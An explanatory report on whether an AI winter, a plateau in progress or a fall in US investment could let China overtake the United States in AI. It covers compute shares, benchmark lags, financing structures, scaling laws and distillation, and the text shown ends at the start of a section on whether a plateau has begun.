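# Could an AI winter or a fall in US investment let another country take the lead in AI?

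## What would it mean for another country to pull ahead in AI?

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies make the most capable AI models, own most of the specialised computers those models depend on, and spend far more on both than companies anywhere else. China comes second, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race". The American position depends heavily on money, so a slump in AI, or in the investment behind it, could conceivably give China the lead. How plausible that is depends on the kind of slump and on what "the lead" means.

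### How developers build and run a model

Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs that read and write text, computer code and often images. Each model is made up of an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of an English word long, in a vast collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, the developer adjusts the weights to make the next ones slightly better. After training on trillions of tokens, the model writes fluently. The developer then gives it problems in programming, mathematics and other subjects, and adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely.

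All of that is training. Running the finished model also takes computing power, because a computer must use the model's weights again to produce each token of a reply. Developers pay for training before they can sell the model, while the cost of running it grows with the number of people who use it.

This computing power is known as compute, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and its developer runs many smaller experiments first. Buildings, cooling and power supply add to the cost. Spending on chips and data centres is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets.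 Most of it comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, estimates that the biggest American technology companies' share of this spending will be about $670 billion in 2026.

Hyperscalers can pay for AI with income from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. Investors judge how long these companies can sustain the spending by their free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure. Younger developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on outside investors, who watch annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription and usage income expressed as a yearly rate. Chinese developers may also draw on government guidance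 funds, which are public funds that invest state money alongside private money in industries the government has chosen.

Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish the weights. In *Open Language Models* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses "open weights" for models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The download is free, but running the model may not be cheap. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out in an interview for the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop computer. It needs advanced chips in the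 cloud, almost all of them from American firms. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens for access, more than Anthropic and OpenAI charged for some versions of their flagship models.

### What could slow American AI

Writers often confuse AI winters, plateaus and market corrections. An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after AI fails to meet expectations. A plateau is a period in which more computing power, data and money do little to improve what AI models can do. A market correction is a sharp fall in the price of AI-related shares and in investors' willingness to lend or invest. Each can happen alone or lead to another, and a long plateau would probably cause both a correction and a winter.

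A market correction can happen while AI progress and investment continue. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with OpenAI's best. The following week the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, a US record, according to *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) by the security firm Recorded Future. Models kept improving and American companies raised their spending. This was a small correction centred on one company; a full one would reach lenders too. Britain had a winter without a crash in the 1970s, when the government cut its support for AI after the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that the field had disappointed. There were no AI shares to fall, and chess programs kept getting stronger as computers got faster. A plateau on its own is easiest to picture in the future. Suppose the models of 2028 had ten times the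 compute of their predecessors but were barely better. Businesses that had only begun to use AI could keep buying it for years, and revenue and share prices might hold up.

AI development could also slow without disappointed investors or stalled research. A government might slow it on purpose. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, considers this possibility on the condition that China shows similar restraint. Local obstacles could also stop construction, such as when residents fight a data centre and a county refuses the permit, or when the electricity grid has no spare capacity. The Carnegie Endowment called the American lead in computing "fragile", citing grid capacity and permits.

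These triggers would not all affect the same countries. Chinese developers use much the same methods as American ones, so a plateau would slow them too. A Wall Street correction would mostly hurt companies that raise money there. If a county in Virginia refuses a data center, that slows only American construction, and a developer with enough money can try another county or country.

### Best models, most compute, widest use

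A country can lead in AI by having the best models, having the most compute, or using AI most widely. The same country won't necessarily lead in all three.

The American advantage is largest in compute. The United States has 72% of the AI computing capacity that has gone into use worldwide since 2022, and China has about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. The American share of new capacity was higher still in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report puts China's share at about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their combined performance, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips. They do so partly because of export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment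 to China and some other countries.

The United States has seven times China's compute, but its lead in the quality of models is only a matter of months. An analogy in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) helps to explain this. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many units, make them as cheaply, or try out as many new designs. In the same way, a Chinese developer can gather enough chips for one excellent model while the country as a whole remains short of chips to serve customers and run experiments. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which puts the American compute advantage at five to one and the lead in models at three to six months, adds that both countries divide their chips many ways, so no single American developer has the whole national stock.

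Wide use is harder to measure. Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology into everyday use, across an economy or across countries. The JPMorganChase analysts think the US government is betting that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, while the Chinese government is betting that cheaper, "good enough" models will matter more once they are in wide use. Recorded Future's analysts also expected diffusion to determine who benefits most, but in 2025 they could not tell in which country AI had spread further. Patents, the only indicator they cited, favoured China in many industries.

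A country's lead in compute can even help a rival gain a lead in use. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services that secure the American advantage also give Chinese models a platform on which to spread. So anyone who claims that China would "win" from an American slump needs to specify what it would win at. Lower capital expenditure would slow the growth of American compute fairly directly, but it would not remove the chips already in place. Its effect on who has the best model or the most users would be slower and less certain.

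### The gap in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, leads the publicly available models. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. The strongest Chinese open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, led the open-weight models in cybersecurity in October.

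*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a public closed model, one with private weights, had matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before Raschka's post of 3 December, which gives a lag of about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

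The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking and related skills. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also dates from October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

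Some other estimates of the lag are shorter, and some are longer. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general abilities has averaged four months since January 2026. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that a Chinese model from June 2026 lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. In November, Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers led by six to nine months.

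Some of this spread comes from the choice of test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. This is likely because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without improving the ability being tested. If so, the private tests are the better guide, and the three-month figure probably understates the gap.

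The gap also depends on when it is measured, so two very different figures from the same season can both be correct. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight release.

All these figures cover only released models, and companies test their best systems privately before selling them. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners about two weeks before releasing it to the public. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. Chinese companies may also hold models back, and some of their models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models only approximates the gap between China and the United States.

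### Catching up and pulling ahead

A country is catching up with the US when the gap between them shrinks. It pulls ahead in models when its best model beats the best American one across a broad range of tests and its later releases keep that lead.

Most of the evidence that people offer for a coming Chinese lead shows Chinese models getting closer while remaining behind. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. In May 2025, Recorded Future's analysts estimated that the lag was three to six months and shrinking. They still judged China unlikely to overtake the United States in any lasting way by 2030, though they allowed that Chinese models might do better at times or in some sectors. Eighteen months later, most estimates of the lag are still three to six months or longer.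 The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep gaining valuable new abilities.

One way for followers to catch up is distillation, in which a developer puts hundreds of thousands or millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. McGuire says this lets a company skip a significant part, but not all, of a very expensive process. The leading American developers and the White House accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a massive scale. The White House also said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire concluded that China was growing more dependent on American technology even as it kept pace.

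Distillation works only while another developer has a better model to train on. It can bring a developer most of the way to the frontier, but to go further, the developer has to pay for its own experiments and run them on its own chips. Stronger evidence for a change of leader would be a Chinese model that outscored every American model, a rising Chinese share of the world's new compute, or American developers distilling Chinese models because those were better.

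## Why do some analysts expect a US downturn to help China?

Analysts who expect a US downturn to help China think American companies would pull back more than Chinese companies would. Few claim that the downturn would make Chinese developers any better. They disagree about what China would gain. Some expect it to win foreign customers, while others expect the whole balance of power between the two countries to shift in its favor.

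### Leaving customers to China

The fullest version of the argument is in *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance*, a commentary that the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House published in December 2025. By then, the head of OpenAI had called investors "overexcited" and the Bank of England had warned of a "sharp correction" in technology shares.

The argument rested on two perceived weaknesses in American AI. Language models seemed to be reaching a plateau, though the models of 2026 do not support this. Developers also had no clear way to make a profit, because hundreds of millions of people used chatbots but far fewer paid for them. If investors lost patience, companies short of money would lay off skilled staff and raise prices, perhaps so far that AI became too expensive to spread widely. They would also look for customers with dependable budgets, such as the Pentagon,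 which had awarded contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

In a US downturn, American companies would sell to governments and buyers who could pay premium prices, leaving much of the remaining world market to Chinese companies. One analyst thinks Chinese companies would suit that market well because they favour smaller, cheaper open models and steady practical improvements. Cheap Chinese products have already won markets this way in mobile phones, solar power and electric vehicles. Developing countries that are losing foreign aid would have particular reason to choose cheaper products, and China could supply AI along with the networks it builds abroad under its Digital Silk Road programme.

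The author expects the gain to last because of switching costs, or what a customer has to spend to change supplier. If a health ministry runs a Chinese model on a Chinese cloud and builds its patient records system around both, moving to an American model could mean replacing the cloud and rewriting the records system too. Chinese AI would become the standard across much of the world, which the author warns could expose its users to espionage and hidden "kill-switches".

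The prediction is about diffusion, or how widely each country's AI is used, and depends very little on who has the best model. Even if American research carried on as before and American developers stayed ahead on every test, they could still lose most of the world's users, because those users couldn't afford their models. The author concedes that China's system is "not watertight from shocks" and calls the whole scenario "only one hypothetical future".

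The turn to defence may also be a smaller retreat than it sounds. In an August 2026 essay for the Indian magazine The Week, Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral researcher in Pune, suggests that military work would soften a downturn. American programmes that put AI into command systems, logistics and autonomous platforms have their own timetables, and a fall in Nvidia's valuation wouldn't end them. But Mahajan is writing about military power and doesn't say whether those programmes would pay for new research.

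### Who keeps building

The Chatham House commentary barely explains why American money would disappear so quickly. In *The AI Financial Fault Line*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, Cytera (2026) looks for an explanation in how American technology companies finance one another.

Nvidia, for example, has guaranteed as much as $105 billion of the lease and power costs of OpenAI's data centre in Ohio, and OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips in return. The guarantees cost Nvidia little while OpenAI does well, but if OpenAI had too few customers, Nvidia could lose the chip sales and owe money on the guarantees at the same time. Similarly, the chip designer Marvell sold Google a warrant, which is a right to buy shares on agreed terms, for up to $12.2 billion of Marvell stock. Google earns most of that right by buying enough of Marvell's chips.

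In both deals the supplier supports or rewards its own customer's demand. Cytera worries that investors may not be able to tell how much demand comes from independent end users. If demand fell short of expectations, the damage could spread from equipment sales to data centre revenue, and then to customers' creditworthiness and the value of the shares that suppliers hold in them. Cytera doesn't think a crash is inevitable, and accepts that such guarantees can help sound projects get started.

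Chinese AI relies more on state funds, state banks and local governments than US AI does. In a long slump, these bodies could refinance weak projects, steer purchases towards domestic suppliers and keep strategic companies in business. They would have reason to do so even if returns were low, because the Chinese government also wants to stop depending on foreign technology. Cytera also lists the drawbacks: duplicate projects, heavily indebted local governments, and state banks that roll over bad loans when they should force a restructuring.

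State banks' willingness to keep funding weak projects wastes money, but it also helps an industry last through a downturn. A private lender might shut down a half-empty data centre, while a state bank might extend the loan for another three years. The extension ties up money that could do more good elsewhere, but it keeps engineers employed and learning how to build and run data centres. Cytera calls this keeping the "industrial learning curve" moving while competitors pause.

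Cytera nevertheless writes that a Western correction "would not automatically make China the winner". China would still lack the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools, and its AI companies have yet to turn heavy spending on infrastructure into sustainable revenue. Mahajan agrees that companies funded by state banks don't face the sudden withdrawals of money that venture-backed companies do, but thinks a bust could worsen China's chip shortage by leaving the industry with fewer, larger and more cautious suppliers.

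State finance also has limits. In an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which the Chinese site Huxiu republished in translation, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt describe both the US and China as under strain. They argue that a great power can usually manage only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide strategic commitments and generous welfare. Borrowing to stay in the AI race makes the choice harder, whether the lender is Wall Street or a state bank.

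### Staking the country on AI

Graham Allison, a Harvard professor, argued in *Foreign Policy* in August 2026 that the United States had bet its economy and security on AI, and he worried about how much else would fall if AI companies did. Even before June, AI companies made up more than 40% of the American stock market's value. They accounted for 85% of the year's rise in the S&P 500, and AI data centres made up half of all American business investment.

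Allison describes three groups that keep driving up US investment in AI, each with its own reason to continue after investors begin to have doubts. Companies are trying to make trillions of dollars. Economic officials hope AI will bring enough growth to rescue them from a budget deficit of nearly 6% of national output. Security strategists believe the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across the full range of mental work, would gain a decisive and irreversible advantage.

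The bust he describes could happen without a plateau. In Bank of America's July survey, fund managers named a bursting AI bubble as the greatest risk to markets, and the consultancy Bain estimated that technology companies would need $2 trillion in additional AI revenue to earn a profit on what they were building. DeepSeek was charging about 28 cents for output that cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If cheap rivals keep American developers from charging enough to repay their investors, Chinese competition could help cause the slump that would benefit China.

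China has bet far less on AI than the US has, and Allison estimates that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about a tenth as much on it in 2025 as the American hyperscalers did. He doesn't attribute the gap to a lack of money, since China has sovereign wealth funds worth $3.6 trillion. The Chinese government plans to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and Allison sees no evidence of a secret state project to reach AGI first. According to the translation's editors, he fears that a failure of the American bet would cause an economic shock that could exceed those of 2000 and 2008, disrupt plans for defence investment, and severely damage confidence in American power.

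Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment and Athanasios Platias of the University of Piraeus use Allison's phrase for this, a "cosmic bet", in an essay for CFIR, the Council for International Relations in Greece. They compare the two countries to investors. The United States has put most of its money into one asset, AI, while China holds a portfolio that also includes batteries, robotics, shipbuilding and biotechnology. Concentrating brings higher returns than diversifying if the forecast is right, but larger losses if it is wrong. An American lead in software also could not quickly make up for weakness elsewhere. For example, AI might help to design a better submarine, but someone would still have to build the shipyard. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* raised a similar concern earlier, that the United States could be in "real trouble" if AGI proved a bust after the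 government had also suppressed renewable energy.

Levite and Platias add that China "has not necessarily found a superior model", and they list misallocation, overcapacity and political rigidity among its risks. Their argument also doesn't depend on China leading in AI. Even if Chinese AI disappointed as badly as American AI, China would gain ground because it had more to fall back on.

Pranoy Jainendran makes the most far-reaching prediction, in an essay for ORF Middle East, part of an Indian research institute. Jainendran argues that a burst bubble would let China become the leading technological power, and that a long American recession might also speed up the move away from the dollar, weaken alliances such as AUKUS, and embolden China over Taiwan. Jainendran offers little to show how one of these events would lead to the next.

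Cytera wants regulators to make companies disclose their guarantees, and banks to test how their projects would fare in a downturn. Jainendran wants the United States to keep the bubble going until the economy regains its balance, as the essay says China did in the 2000s. The plan includes controlling the release of major AI breakthroughs so that new methods don't make existing data centres obsolete before they have paid for themselves. This looks self-defeating, because it would deliberately slow American progress and Chinese developers would have no reason to wait.

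Mahajan thinks other countries could also gain, and that a crash would do the least harm to those whose institutions already use AI. India has focused on public systems such as Aadhaar (digital identity), UPI (payments) and BHASHINI (language tools), so a fall in the value of frontier developers would hurt it less, and its relative position might improve. The European Union would also escape the worst losses, but it could miss its chance to shape world rules through its AI Act, because those rules would have little to govern if the technology stalled.

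### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out formally. Put together, their reasons for expecting China to take the lead come to five premises:

1. AI progress stalls, or the money for American AI dries up.
2. American research shrinks as a result.
3. Chinese research does not shrink as much.
4. China has the chips and the talent to use the opening.
5. China's gain lasts.

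All five steps have to hold, so the argument can be unlikely even if each step is likely. As an illustration, if each step had a 70% chance of being true once the earlier ones were, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%.

| Premise | Chatham House | Cytera | Allison | ORF Middle East | The Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Progress or money fails | Argues it | Takes it as a condition | Argues it | Argues it | Takes it as a condition |
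| 2. US research shrinks | Expects layoffs | Expects investment cuts | Implies it | Asserts it | Leaves it open |
| 3. Chinese research shrinks less | Argues it | Argues it for investment | Implies it | Implies it | Argues it for finance |
| 4. China has chips and talent | Touches on chips | Doubts it on chips | Argues it | Leaves it unargued | Doubts it on chips |
| 5. The gain lasts | Argues it for users | Suggests it | Suggests it for users | Asserts it | Leaves it unargued |

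The premise that American research would decline has the least support. Cytera explains why investors might stop paying for data centres, and the Chatham House author expects companies to shed skilled staff, but neither estimates how far research would fall. Jainendran states without argument that a crash could "fracture innovation pipelines". A company that halved its construction budget might still protect its best researchers and give them a larger share of the chips it already owned. A forecast that China will have the best models depends on American research declining, but the Chatham House forecast about customers could hold without it, since higher American prices would be enough to drive buyers away.

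Allison argues most directly that China could take advantage of a US downturn. He says Chinese companies are good at getting round American chip restrictions, and points to DeepSeek, which built a nearly competitive model with 200 engineers on about $150,000 a year. He also cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who estimates that half of the world's top AI talent is in China. The Chatham House author doesn't discuss talent, and the author's only points about chips are that some get past export controls and that the controls may push China to develop its own. Jainendran notes that China dominates the mining of rare-earth minerals used in AI hardware, but doesn't explain how it would turn them into advanced chips.

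These analysts give stronger reasons to think China would keep the users it gained than to think it would keep a technical lead. Allison compares China's open models to Android, which Google gave away to phone makers and which now runs 70% of the world's smartphones. Switching costs could likewise hold customers long after American prices had come down again. A health ministry's contract with a Chinese supplier, for example, may keep an American company out of that ministry for a decade, though the company could still train a better model. Cytera's learning curve comes closest to explaining why Chinese developers might stay ahead technically, but Cytera doesn't estimate how long the advantage would last once American investors returned.

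## Would a plateau in AI progress let other countries catch up?

A plateau would probably help Chinese developers catch up with American ones, but they would have little chance of pulling ahead because their own progress would slow too. The results of 2026 give little reason to think that a plateau has begun.

### Why extra compute buys less and less

Training a model with more compute lowers its error, which here means how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Some of this error will never go away, because no one can be certain which word a writer will choose next. Researchers have found that the rest, the reducible error, falls in a regular way that they call a scaling law:

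reducible error = A × C^(−α)

C is the compute that went into training, A is a constant, and α is a small positive number. The smaller α is, the more compute it takes to lower the error.

Suppose α is 0.05 and the leader has ten times as much compute as the follower. If the follower's reducible error is 1.00, the leader's is 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. If both then increase their compute a millionfold, the follower's error falls to 0.50 and the leader's to 0.45. The leader still has ten times the compute and 11% less error, but the difference in their errors has halved, from about 0.11 to about 0.05.

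How fast the gap shrinks depends on α. An influential 2020 estimate was 0.057, close to the value in the example. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 0.155, a value from later research. With that value, the gap in the example would start at 0.30 and end below 0.04, and halving the error would take about 90 times as much compute instead of a million times as much.

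Under a scaling law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible error by the same percentage, however large the models already are. These are diminishing returns, but they aren't a plateau. On a plateau, the next tenfold increase would cut the error by a much smaller percentage than the last one did.

### Rich and poor developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how a leader might lose its margin, starting from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips and algorithms had both improved. Falling costs let poorer developers build what only richer ones could afford before. But the richer ones also get more for their money, so they normally stay ahead and discover new abilities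 first.

The exception is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs could already read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a hundred times its rivals' compute could gain little from it on that task. Because the leader can barely improve, followers catch up until everyone reads digits about equally well. Pilz and colleagues thought that steeply diminishing returns could have a similar effect even without a ceiling.

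Gundlach and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), modelled this by comparing a developer whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold every year with one that spends $1,000 and never increases it. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. The big spender's effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year and the small developer's about fourfold. The gap in error widens for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. With the 2020 estimate of α, the gap in error peaks after about ten years.

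They also tried slowing or stopping the growth in spending after five years, as might happen if energy or training data ran short. This hardly changed the gap, because extra spending was by then lowering the error very little. If returns diminish this fast, a fall in US investment would barely reduce American developers' lead in models, because the investment would no longer be giving them much of a lead.

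The data on real models are less clear. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model on the market with the best one that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, and found that the two models' scores had converged. When they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow. Their calculation also assumes that every developer has the same algorithms, but leading developers have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

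*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers' new models improve most in the skills where their previous models were weak. Diminishing returns could explain this pattern, but the data can't show that they are the cause, because developers may also work hardest on whatever their models do badly.

### From error to ability

A small difference in error can make a large difference to the work a model can do, which is what its users care about. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, explains this with a task of many steps that must all go right. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that length to 138 steps.

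If errors per step fall at the same rate as reducible error, the worked example looks quite different when measured by task length. The table sets the follower's starting error and task length both to 1.00.

| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible error at the start | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Reducible error after millionfold growth | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Task length at the start | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
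| Task length after millionfold growth | 2.00 | 2.24 | 0.24 |

The gap in error has halved and the gap in task length has doubled, although the two models are the same.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes in the long run on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. If the measure has no maximum, as with task length, the gap closes only if the score grows extremely slowly. Even a score that rises by one point each time developers square their compute, say from a million units to a trillion, grows too fast for the gap to close.

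The strongest chess programs, for example, may keep improving with more compute for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human champion. A better program is therefore no more useful for beating people, though it may help a lot against other programs.

In much everyday work, improving a model beyond a certain level adds little. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, says in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. A plateau would therefore matter least where Chinese models are already good enough, and most in long research projects or in cyberattacks on an active defender. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that export controls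 can only delay China's progress in abilities that stop being more useful past a certain level, but could keep China behind in other abilities for as long as the controls hold.

### If the leader stops

Both developers kept growing in the worked example. If American developers instead stopped adding compute while Chinese developers doubled theirs every year, a tenfold gap would close in about 3.3 years. If the Americans merely slowed to 50% growth a year, it would take eight years. A tenfold gap is a realistic starting point, and the actual gap may be larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

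Whether the follower takes the lead in the fourth year depends on why the leader stopped. If the leader ran out of money, more compute still improves models, so the follower can overtake it by doubling its compute again. If the leader stopped because progress had plateaued, another doubling will help the follower as little as it would have helped the leader. China could then end up with more chips than the United States but no better models.

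China might still benefit from more time in other ways, for example by building up its own chip production. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about the longer run.

The newsletter Interconnected made an early case that a plateau could help China in late 2024, when news reports suggested that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all seeing diminishing returns. If scaling stopped producing worthwhile gains, the most advanced chips would matter less and export controls would be less effective. Competition would then move to applications, where Chinese companies might have a small advantage because their engineers work long hours and they have many experienced product managers. The newsletter called both steps "big if's" and considered an early end to scaling unlikely.

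By then developers had found another use for compute. OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and several other developers built similar models within months. A plateau in one method may therefore last only until a developer finds another and takes the lead.

American companies would have an advantage in that search. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, and Epoch AI notes that many of the field's biggest innovations came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most compute. These include language models built on the transformer, the design nearly all of them now use, and reasoning models such as o1. A developer with few chips does have more reason to try risky ideas that might save compute, while a company planning an enormous training run may prefer familiar methods. Epoch AI still expects developers with more compute to find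 more innovations. If so, the American stock of chips would still be valuable during a plateau.

A slowdown would also make "months behind" a poor measure of the gap. At the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues use, a leader's effective compute grows tenfold in a little over ten months, so a follower with a tenth of the compute is about that far behind. This is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. If spending stopped growing in both countries and only chips and algorithms improved, the same tenfold gap would eventually amount to about 20 months. By that measure, China would seem to have fallen further behind, even though the gap in error between Chinese and American models kept shrinking.

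### Learning from the leader

Followers get many of their ideas from the leader, so they would slow down if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that pauses its AI development while a rival carries on. The rival starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas close about 11% of the remaining gap each month. The paper takes its estimate that the rival would need 12 months to catch up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. This implies that 81% of the rival's progress at the start comes from the leader. As the gap narrows, the rival has less left to learn from the leader, so it takes a year to close a six-month lag. A rival with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

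These numbers are illustrative, and they apply to a pause, in which anyone who keeps doing research still makes progress. On a plateau, the follower's own research would also produce smaller and smaller gains as the follower approached the leader's level. Catching up would probably take longer than in Gan's model, and the follower would have no easy way to go beyond that level.

Followers can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. But copying takes time, and the leader can copy too. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day it came out, training a model with it might take three months. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

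Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, gives followers more direct help. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

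Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a developer's compute several times as effective, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it. Distillation also works less well for small models. When DeepSeek trained other models on answers from its own R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. A model usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of problems, and the follower has to pay for that training itself.

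People who follow Chinese AI disagree about how much of its progress distillation explains. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan also told a House committee in written testimony that distillation does not fully explain China's progress. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, gave Osmonbekov an example of another possible factor, a roughly tenfold cut by Chinese developers in the calculations a model needs to relate each piece of text to the others.

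*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that losing access to American models might not hurt Chinese developers very much, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback. Independent developers would suffer most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that developers can now use strong open-weight models as teachers, so they need Claude or GPT less.

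On a plateau, though, Chinese developers might keep their access to American models, but no better ones would appear for them to learn from. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to train one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too heavily on this technique, known as distillation, could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

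In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the abilities of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. They think the current gap in months matters less than what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. Only the homegrown part could let a Chinese developer overtake a stalled leader, and the dispute over distillation shows how uncertain the size of that part is.

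### Is there a plateau?

The reports of late 2024 suggested that AI was levelling off. A year later, the Chatham House commentary also relied partly on the view that language models were reaching a plateau.

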